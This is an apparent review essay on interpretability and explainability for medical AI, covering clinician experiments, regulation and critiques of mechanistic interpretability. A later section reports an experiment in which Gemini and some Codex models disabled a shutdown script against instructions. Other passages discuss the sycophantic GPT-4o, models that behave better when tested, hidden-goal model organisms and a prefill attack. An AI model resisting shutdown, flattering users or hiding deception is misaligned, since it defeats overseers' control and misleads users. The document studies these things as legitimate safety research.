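The premise that an interpretable model can be just as accurate doesn't hold for most uses of language models. A short list of rules cannot read a discharge summary or draft a reply to a patient. Rudin's proposed ban applies only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, so it would not affect these uses.

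Hospitals may still use language models for tasks that don't need them. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites an interpretable model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods. Similarly, a regression might estimate the risk of readmission from age, diagnoses and earlier stays as well as a language model does. Rudin's weaker proposal would require the vendor to report how the two compare.

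Some developers have tried to make the language model itself interpretable. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is a concept bottleneck model, which passes its computation through a layer of named concepts that its developers chose in advance. According to *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the model has 8.4 billion parameters and a layer of 33,732 medical concepts. For each input it computes an activation between 0 and 1 for every concept, and a user can replace any of these values before the computation continues. Because the developers train the model to represent these concepts, nobody has to guess afterwards what a feature means, as people do with an SAE.

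This answers the labelling problem, but it answers Rudin less well. She reasons that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two, and no doctor could read 33,732 values. The model may also learn to send information around the named concepts, and changing a concept would then have little effect. Basu and colleagues cite earlier theoretical and experimental work on this problem, and in their own triage test, changing the relevant concepts did no better than changing random ones. Other researchers train sparse models whose circuits are easier to trace, but that work belongs to the case for complete understanding.

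### Testing instead of explaining

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accept that explaining how a model behaves in general can be useful, but they object to explanations of its prediction for one patient. As Cinà and colleagues report the objection, users often cannot tell whether such an explanation is sensible and fall back on an unwarranted intuition. For example, if a saliency map highlights part of a scan where the doctor recognises a kidney, the doctor cannot tell whether the model also detected a kidney or responded to something else in the same place.

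They also worry that explanations make people trust a model too much. In *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute article about her 2020 talk, Ghassemi cites an experiment in which participants who saw the formula behind a model's predictions were less likely to catch obvious errors than those who didn't see it. This result is also a problem for Rudin, who recommends this kind of transparency. Her models may still be easier for developers to debug, but a readable formula does not guarantee that its readers will notice a mistake.

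If individual explanations are unreliable but increase trust, a doctor is better off knowing how well the model performs and for which patients it is likely to fail. Ghassemi and her co-authors therefore recommend thorough validation, including tests on patients from outside the institution that developed the model. Other critics compare AI with medicines, which doctors prescribe if trials show they work, even if nobody knows why.

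Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals can have both validation and explanations, and that developers could use explanations to discard an implausible model before spending money on a trial. They add that the kidney problem mostly affects images, because single pixels mean nothing, whereas a doctor can judge whether it makes sense for a prediction to depend on a patient's glucose. They also note that clinical trials are slow and expensive and often recruit unrepresentative patients. This is true but doesn't help their case much, because the weaknesses of trials don't make explanations more accurate.

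The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Ghassemi wants explanations for audits, and even Rudin concedes that an explained black box can help developers. She mentions a network that responded to the word "portable" on X-ray images, a label for the type of machine, and says an explanation would have exposed the problem. The dispute is mainly about whether to show explanations to the treating doctor.

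An SAE feature label such as "cardiomegaly" is more specific than a coloured patch on an X-ray, but people chose the label, and the doctor cannot tell from one chart whether it fits. SAE features therefore do not solve the kidney problem on their own. Researchers have to test the label on many cases before the doctor sees it, and this testing is a kind of validation.

Language models are also harder to validate because they will respond to almost any question, whereas a stroke score produces one kind of number for one kind of patient. Detecting rare errors takes very large tests. If a model makes no serious errors in n independent cases, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its error rate is about 3/n. A flawless run of 300 cases is therefore compatible with an error rate of 1 per cent, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 flawless cases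 that resemble the ones the hospital will see. Interpretability tools cannot yet provide such a bound with less effort. A hospital's most practical option is probably to restrict the model to a few tasks that the hospital has the resources to test.

### Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

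Participants first diagnosed two patients without help, with an average accuracy of 73.0 per cent. They then saw six more with an AI model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see image-based explanations as well. Accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points from the baseline:

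| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped modestly, but even 7.2 points is well short of the loss. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the explanations showed the model focusing entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. Her team had expected participants to notice this and ignore the predictions. But the survey took place online, and radiologists might have read the images more critically.

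There is some evidence that explanations can help some experts with some tasks. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions with an AI model. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the model's predictions alone, and they were better at following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones.

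Newer experiments use language models, which can give explanations in sentences. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases with images to 101 American radiologists. One group had no AI support. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with the plain diagnosis.

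Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their detailed results give less support for this. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80 per cent of cases against 75), so the radiologists in that group received better advice. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning, but the advantage was not significant in cases where all formats were equally right or wrong. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4 per cent of the time with reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the plain diagnosis. With the list of five diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice and its wrong explanation 80.0 per cent of the time.

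Showing sources is another way to let doctors check an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

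Their reactions depended heavily on whether a citation seemed to support the model:

| Physician's view of the citations | Wrong at first, adopted the model's correct answer | Right at first, resisted the model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to take citations seriously, because the model was right 92.9 per cent of the time on questions where most raters found a supporting citation and 65.8 per cent of the time on the others. But people find it hard to dismiss a usually reliable signal when it is wrong. The right-hand column contains only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the preference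 in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, for answers tied to identified sources over written justifications alone.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased how often participants followed correct advice, from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased answers greatly reduced the benefit physicians got from a model, and that adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

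Experience may protect people somewhat from being misled by explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease in which explanations made lay people more likely to accept a model's errors, while experienced physicians were more resistant.

Most of these results support Ghassemi's worry about individual explanations, although Senoner's study is an exception. They don't settle the question for mechanistic tools, because none of these experiments showed clinicians SAE features or attribution graphs. A version of Jabbour's experiment could test such tools by randomly giving some doctors the internal features of a deliberately biased model and counting how many of its errors they reject. Until someone runs such a trial, hospitals have little reason to assume that mechanistic explanations will protect patients better than the older kinds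 did.

### What the law requires

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include many AI-based medical devices. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover topics such as accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against trusting it too much, and override it.

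Basu and colleagues overstate what the Act requires when they cite it as an example of regulation that mandates interpretability. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what may help people read an output, and a developer could try to satisfy the article with good documentation, warnings and training.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The right covers listed uses, including emergency patient triage, but not every diagnosis in which a medical device played a part. Rudin complained that earlier European rules did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model. Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful" explanations but sets no test of faithfulness either.

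The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, looks for a plain-language account of the software's method, underlying data and validation results.

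"Basis" here means the medical grounds for a recommendation and a general account of the method, not a trace of the computation. This definition suits software that applies a published guideline, but it is harder to apply to a language model, because the grounds the model writes down may not be what produced its answer. A doctor can still judge whether the recommendation is sound by checking those grounds against the guideline. However, Chanda's results suggest that some doctors will accept a wrong recommendation if its sources look right.

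For software that counts as a device, Basu and colleagues cite 2025 draft guidance in which the FDA emphasises transparency throughout a product's life and expects clinicians to be able to identify a model's errors.

None of these rules requires that a hospital, doctor or patient have access to a model's weights or activations, or that the developer use mechanistic interpretability. A developer may offer evidence from mechanistic interpretability, but can also comply in other ways.

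### What buyers need

A hospital considering an interpretability product has practical concerns that the law doesn't settle. According to *From "Understanding Neurons" to Production-Ready Interpretability*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, buyers want repeatable results, a way to revalidate the tool after the model changes, and a measured benefit over strong baselines. These criteria are reasonable, but the post has little authority because it cites no survey of buyers and the forum's automated filter rejected it under a rule against text written with language models.

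A hospital that retrains an SAE and audits the same model again might get a different list of concepts for the same patient. A vendor could reuse the same SAE for every audit, which would make the lists consistent but wouldn't show that they are right.

Revalidating the explanations could be expensive. When the developer updates a language model, its activations may change, and the old probes, features and labels may no longer fit. Someone would then have to pay for new SAEs and for physicians to label the features again. A hospital that uses the model only through a vendor's online service cannot do this work because it has no access to the activations. It would depend on the vendor to repeat the audit and report the results honestly. The hospital would also have to repeat its own clinical tests after an update, but those require only the model's answers.

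To measure the benefit, the hospital could compare clinicians who use the tool with clinicians who have the same model and a cheaper safeguard, such as a separate allergy check. The comparison should measure how many harmful errors reach patients, how many correct recommendations clinicians reject, and how much time they spend. A simple risk score would need the same test, but auditing it again after a change would take much less work because the whole model fits on one page.

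## The case against reverse-engineering neural networks

A pneumonia score fits on one page because it consists of a few rules. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that nobody could write such a page for a large language model. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

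Critics of reverse-engineering oppose starting from neurons and circuits and building up to an account of the whole model. According to the 2026 paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, many researchers assume that activations contain features, that layers combine these features into circuits, and that the circuits carry out algorithms people can at least partly understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that nobody has shown that a model's reasoning consists of steps a person could grasp.

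### The record so far

They describe the returns from more than a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent" and give five examples. Feature visualisation, which dates from 2015, is a method for finding what activates a single neuron in an image classifier. Some neurons seemed to detect whiskers, but many turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. Saliency maps looked convincing until researchers set layers of a model to random values and found that the maps barely changed.

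Researchers collected the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model, and saw a clear pattern. The pattern vanished on a different dataset. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. These components performed worse when the team slightly changed the format of the questions. Google DeepMind's researchers also deprioritised sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after disappointing results.

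Criticism of saliency maps fits poorly here because they are not a mechanistic method. "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" is more worrying for medicine. It reports that the sentences that most activate a neuron can suggest different concepts in different datasets. Similarly, physicians who name a sparse autoencoder feature after reading the notes that activate it most might choose a different name if the notes came from another hospital.

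Progress in reverse-engineering neural networks has been slow and partial, but there has been some. The Chinchilla work took great effort and produced a partial explanation. Researchers have also explained some narrow behaviours quite well, such as how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, chooses the right name to complete a sentence about two people. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as real progress but says a substantial gap remains between it and explaining planning or deception in the largest models.

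In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that interpretability has already led to better models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image network was responding to, and used it to design one that was then among the best at recognising images. The discovery of induction heads, attention components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Studies of how transformers represent word order led to methods that let them handle much longer texts.

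These examples are evidence against the claim that the field has produced nothing. But Potts treats informal analysis of any kind as interpretability, a much broader category than reverse-engineering. His examples are also about building more capable models, whereas a hospital wants to know whether it can rely on a model.

Potts concedes that he has no safety success story for interpretability. He cites the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and its developers fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

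### Neural networks as complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott blame the poor record on the nature of neural networks. In a complex system, a huge number of parts interact weakly and nonlinearly, and the whole has properties that a few parts alone do not. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. People often cannot explain even their own choices, such as why they parked in one space rather than the one beside it. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is ambitious to expect a complete account of a model that may be similarly complex.

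Potts replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed them and they are closed, deterministic systems. Researchers can record every activation, change one component and run the same input again, which no neurologist can do with a patient. This makes measurement much easier but doesn't guarantee that anyone can summarise the results.

The comparison with weather doesn't show that reverse-engineering neural networks will fail. Forecasters can ignore molecules because they have physical laws for pressure, heat and moisture that describe mechanisms at a higher level. Research on features and circuits is an attempt to find a similar level for neural networks, though it may not succeed. The parking example is also at least as much of a problem for anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning, since it concerns what people can report about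 themselves.

### The compression argument

The article's most important argument is that advanced models are probably too large to be explained briefly. Their weights take up terabytes, each a billion kilobytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps one kilobyte, or about a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott reason that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

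A short explanation has to leave something out, and it tends to omit unusual cases that follow no simple rule, which are often the dangerous ones.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) had made a similar point with games. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, but unbeatable play at Go would need many. Importance is spread so widely across those rules that a player who learned only the top few would miss much of what matters.

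A neural network can be compressible and still be too complex for a person to understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that a model that handles new data well must have learned some structure, which makes a shorter description possible. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) cites a study in which researchers could predict up to 95 per cent of a model's weights from the other 5 per cent. If the same were true of a one-terabyte model, 50 gigabytes would remain, which is 50 million times the size of a one-kilobyte paragraph.

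The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated, in a comment on Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), that a thorough explanation could be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that means at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Reading it would take more than two years at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. This argument about compression seems right if the goal is for one person to grasp the whole model.

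But nobody would need to read all 200,000 pages. Greenblatt imagined that researchers would explain each part separately and then query the result to answer particular questions. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes measuring how faithful and how complex an explanation is, which could show how much accuracy researchers lose by shortening it.

The argument also applies only to explanations that could replace the model. Many questions have much shorter answers. Whether a penicillin allergy affected a particular recommendation, for example, is a yes-or-no question however large the model is. Goodfire's 11-input formula for Alzheimer's shows that a large model can yield a short explanation on a narrow task. But anyone who has the formula can test for the disease without the large model, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict.

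### What the compression argument rules out

Even if the argument is sound, interpretability tools could flag likely errors. A probe for hazardous advice, for example, needs only one useful pattern in the activations.

Developers can also still correct errors using a simplified explanation. But the cases it omits matter more here, because an edit may have side effects that the explanation does not cover. Developers would have to test for them.

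The argument rules out justifying trust in a model with a complete explanation that is short enough for people to understand. An explanation that correctly predicts the model's behaviour in 99.9 per cent of medical consultations would be wrong in about 1,000 out of a million, and many of those would probably involve unusual patients. Interpretability could still add evidence about one particular danger, but a hospital could not treat that evidence as a guarantee of how the model would behave on untested inputs.

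Some critics go further and argue that safety may be impossible to verify from a model's weights, even in principle. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that a network could conceal deception so well that nobody could distinguish it from harmless randomness. But it argues that training produces only certain kinds of algorithm, which are unlikely to be so well hidden. This is plausible but unproven. Barez and colleagues similarly call the field's present limits "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". They point to active research on each limit, but this shows only that people are trying to solve these problems, not that they will succeed.

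### Studying representations from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to study patterns across many neurons instead of reverse-engineering the network. They recommend representation engineering, which *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) presented as a top-down approach inspired by cognitive neuroscience. Hendrycks co-wrote that paper.

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides representation engineering into reading and control. To read a concept, researchers give the model contrasting pairs of inputs, such as instructions to answer honestly and dishonestly, and look for the difference in its activations. To control the model, they shift its activations along that difference. A hospital's software supplier could do the same with pairs of patient notes that differ only in whether they mention an allergy.

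Hendrycks and Hiscott say their group has used representation engineering to make models more honest, remove dangerous knowledge and improve resistance to attacks. They also note that removing entire layers often changes a model's behavior little, which suggests to them that individual components reveal little. But this redundancy is a problem for top-down methods too. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a direction that controls refusal doesn't show that the model represents refusal only there.

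The two camps overlap considerably. Representation reading closely resembles training a linear probe, and mechanistic researchers use both probes and steering. According to *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum post about the article, there is no reason why both approaches cannot be useful. One of the article's readers described an experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model in which removing 13 of 15 SAE features one at a time had almost no effect, but three groups of features that tended to activate together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is weak evidence because the report is brief and the reader was promoting their own paper, but it shows how researchers might use SAEs to find the broader patterns that Hendrycks prefers.

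Greenblatt thinks top-down methods have a clearer path to usefulness because they don't require researchers to explain nearly everything. This is a considerable advantage for a hospital that wants to flag or correct a known kind of error. However, like probes, these methods could easily miss a hazard that nobody had thought of, so they don't solve the problem of justifying trust either.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the "MRI for AI" Amodei hopes for is a better comparison for top-down work than for reverse-engineering. They are right, because an MRI scan can show which areas of the brain are active during a task but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron.

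### Does interpretability reduce risk?

Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), had criticised the field on more practical grounds. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he examined 20 ways interpretability was supposed to make AI safer and disagreed with most of them. His main complaint was that other methods would usually do the same job better.

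Detecting deception was the most prominent of these goals. Segerie doubted there would always be something to detect, because a model might deceive people when an opportunity arises without having planned to. He thought it would be easier to monitor models' written reasoning or to test them with adversarial inputs.

He also rejected the idea of listing all of a model's features and looking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. In medicine, a model needs some representation of a fatal overdose to warn a patient about one, so finding that feature would not help much in judging whether the model's advice is safe.

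Around the end of 2024, Segerie reviewed his own claims and still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat conventional methods at a practical goal outside toy problems. He no longer thought auditing for deception was "out of reach", though he thought it was much simpler without interpretability. SAEs had worked better than he expected, although he noted that an SAE that captures 65 per cent of the variation in a model's activations describes a much worse model. Probes that detected hidden harmful behaviour also impressed him.

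He had been more clearly wrong about other things. He largely withdrew his earlier warning that useful interpretability research might be too dangerous to publish because it would speed up AI development. He also regretted dismissing the value of scientific understanding. In 2023 he had doubted that people could learn anything radically new from a model's internals, but Schut and colleagues then found unfamiliar chess concepts in AlphaZero, a game-playing system, and taught them to skilled players.

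Later evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's audit exercise, some teams used interpretability effectively to find a planted flaw, which supports Segerie's decision to soften his claim about deception. The GPT-4o episode fits his original view that people will usually find problems by observing a model's behaviour. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter from his organisation, CeSIA, argues that the tools rarely give industry anything it can act on.

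Some researchers objected to how Segerie judged the field. Richard Ngo replied that nobody can predict the uses of basic science, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Abram Demski thought that much of Segerie's essay showed only that existing work was unimpressive, which researchers could remedy by doing better work. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind called interpretability a bet on creating new abilities that later safety methods could use. These are good reasons to fund research, but not for a hospital to rely on the tools now.

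### Was the outcome foreseeable?

In December 2025, after Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of strategy, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He said he had been sceptical for years and had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda. He blamed a culture of "genius worship", particularly of Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field and co-founder of Anthropic, and asked why one approach had remained dominant for so long.

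Hendrycks expressed his doubts early, which counts in his favour. Whether the field deferred too much to Olah is harder to judge, and the comment's only evidence is the approach's long dominance. According to Segerie's essay, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were about interpretability. Students may have been following famous researchers, but Segerie also found that the subject was unusually attractive to people with a background in mathematics or machine learning. Hendrycks was shown deference too, as Segerie's essay advised readers who wanted to choose better projects to ask themselves what he would do.

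## The case for task-driven interpretability

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced the change of strategy that Hendrycks called foreseeable. Neel Nanda, an early leader of the field, runs the team that wrote it. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now picks concrete safety problems, measures its progress on them and uses the simplest method that works. It calls this approach pragmatic interpretability.

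Nanda's team and Hendrycks agree that progress toward completely reverse-engineering models has been disappointing. But the team thinks researchers can do useful things with a model's activations even if they understand very little of the model. The team is mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Much of its advice would also apply to medicine, although that is not its subject.

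### Why the team changed course

The team lists several obstacles to complete reverse-engineering. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of going away. Components that compensate for one another make experiments on a single component hard to interpret. Current models also write long passages of reasoning and use tools before they answer, which makes their computation much harder to trace.

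Nanda and his colleagues suspect that networks contain some readable structure that explains the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Researchers have made progress on the structure but little on the tail, which the team is willing to leave unexplained. This seems reasonable for a research programme, but less so for a hospital using a network, since the dangerous cases are often in the tail.

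The team's work on SAEs in 2024 changed how it measures progress. At first it tried to design SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would make an SAE useful. Nanda (2025) admits in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little in the first half of 2024. The team learned more when it tried to use SAEs for tasks. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods usually won when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

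Meanwhile, AI models had started to do things worth explaining. Some could detect when they were being tested and behaved better as a result. Researchers had also become better at building "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a flaw, such as a hidden goal. Because researchers already know what the flaw is, they can check whether a method finds it.

The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five years. People who are confident that AGI is far away have less reason to hurry, though the team thinks frequent feedback speeds up research in any case. The team denies that it changed course to prove its usefulness to Google.

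### Choosing a goal and a task

A focused project begins with a "North Star", a goal that would help AGI go well if researchers achieved it. The goal usually concerns future models, so researchers can't test it directly. Instead, they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track the goal. To check their choice, they ask whether success on the task would convince them that they had made progress towards the goal.

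For example, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, supervised by members of the team, wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. For their proxy task, they put the cue in every training example and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several ideas failed, including removing unwanted concepts from the gradients, the signals that determine how training adjusts each weight. They eventually succeeded by removing the directions for those concepts from the model's activations during training.

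A hospital could face the same problem if all its X-rays of very ill patients came from portable machines. A network trained on them might learn to detect the machine, as in Rudin's example. A method like this might help if the developer had no other images to train on, and a few X-rays from other machines would be enough to start testing it.

Once researchers have a task, the team wants them to try the easy methods first. They can change the prompt, read the model's written reasoning, train a probe or steer the model. They can also try a prefill attack, in which they write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and see how the model continues. If these methods fail, the researchers should find out why before they design a new one, and then compare the new method with the old ones on the same task.

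The team accepts complicated methods that win such comparisons, but it thinks interpretability researchers, including its own members, are too fond of clever techniques. Every added part brings another setting to tune and another place for bugs, and developers are unlikely to run a very complicated method on a large model in daily use. How easy a method is also depends on the laboratory. A group that already has the transcoders needed for attribution graphs should use the graphs routinely.

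### Exploring with a time limit

The team also runs projects that begin with curiosity instead of a task. It advises researchers to start in a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, such as a model that reasons at length or a real case of worrying behaviour. They should explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for an objective test of what they have found. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once. After that, they should try something else.

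Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin followed roughly this path when they studied what a model learns from training in step-by-step reasoning. They took text written by a reasoning model and compared its predictions with those of the base model, the version from before that training. At each token they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the two models give to a possible next token x. D is zero when the models agree exactly. It turned out to be large in only a few places, mainly at the start of sentences such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider an earlier step.

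The base model could reconsider fairly well by itself if someone supplied the word "Wait". This suggested that it already had the skill and that training had mainly taught the reasoning model when to use it. To test this, the researchers let the base model write, used the reasoning model only to decide when the base model should go back, and steered the base model to do so at those points. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers thought of this test only after forming the hypothesis, which the team allows.

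The team insists that the final test should not depend on interpretability concepts. A feature that seems to represent test awareness is weak evidence, because people chose its label. Steering the model with a vector made from test-related prompts gives much more convincing evidence if the model's behaviour changes as researchers predicted.

### Why did Gemini disable its shutdown script?

The team acknowledges that its new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability. It includes steering that controls a model without explaining it, and explanations that don't use the model's activations. Some of its successes, including the shutdown case, are therefore not evidence for mechanistic methods.

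In this experiment, a model solves maths problems at a computer's command line, running the command next_task to get each one. It learns that the computer will shut down after one of these calls, before the model has finished the set. The model can disable a file on the computer called shutdown.sh. Models sometimes did so, even when the prompt explicitly asked them to allow the shutdown. This looked like the self-preservation that AI safety researchers had long worried about.

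The team wanted to know whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was really resisting shutdown. Applying elaborate internal methods to such a large model would have been expensive, so a researcher first read what the model wrote before it acted. Nanda described the results in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. In some runs, the model wrote that it had to solve ten problems and could not do so if the computer shut down. In others, it wrote that the problems were suspiciously easy and that the script might be the real puzzle its user wanted it to solve.

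These passages suggested that the model was trying to reconcile two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. But written reasoning can be misleading. Nanda told Wiblin about models that gave inconsistent answers when researchers reversed the order of two chemical elements in a question, and that justified each answer without ever mentioning the order. The team therefore tested its hypothesis by changing the prompt:

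- It told the model that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the task. The resistance disappeared.
- It told the model that another model would finish the task. Again the resistance disappeared.
- It told the model that, once the task was done, someone would wipe the machine, delete the model and replace it with a better one. The model did not interfere.

The third change provides the best evidence against self-preservation. A model trying to survive would have had more reason to resist deletion than to resist an ordinary shutdown, but deletion after the task no longer conflicted with the instruction to finish it. The team concluded that Gemini had been confused about what its user wanted, and ended the project. Nanda, who had thought the resistance might be real, called the result slightly embarrassing for the more elaborate techniques.

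The conclusion seems right for Gemini in this setting, but it may not hold for other models. Google DeepMind reports that the research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team speculates that such models tend to treat a script like this as a coding puzzle, but it couldn't investigate because the models are closed to outsiders.

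If an AI agent keeps ordering tests after a nurse has told it to stop, the patient suffers the same harm whether the agent is confused or trying to evade control. But the cause affects what the hospital should do next. It might fix a confused agent with a clearer instruction and then test it again, but it should stop using an agent that tries to evade control.

### Nanda's lower expectations

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to make powerful AI highly reliable. The argument is that a deceptive model can say whatever its testers want to hear, but faking its internal computations would be much harder, so researchers have to look inside. He rejected this argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post inspired by Amodei's essay.

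Nanda's main objection to the argument is that it is a double standard to reject tests of behaviour as unreliable when the tools for reading activations are unreliable too. Even if researchers could explain 90 per cent of a model, the deception might be in the rest. He doubts that either approach can give people high confidence in a system far more intelligent than they are, and he roughly defines high confidence as a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He is less sure about the distant future, because many AIs doing research might find methods that people have missed.

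An experiment on editing a model's knowledge shows why he is cautious. Researchers in David Bau's group changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, as if it had replaced the old fact. Later work showed that if a user mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer "Rome". Nanda told Wiblin that the edit had probably drowned out the old fact instead of removing it. The permanent corrections that Barez wants doctors to make could fail in the same way. An edit about iron deficiency might work for the intended patients but also affect answers to unrelated questions.

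Nanda once thought interpretability had a small chance of being enormously useful, but he now thinks it will very likely be moderately useful. He recommends the "Swiss cheese" approach to preventing accidents, which combines several imperfect safeguards so that some catch what others miss. Interpretability would be one of these safeguards, though probably not his first choice, since he thinks monitoring a model's written reasoning is an easier way to improve safety.

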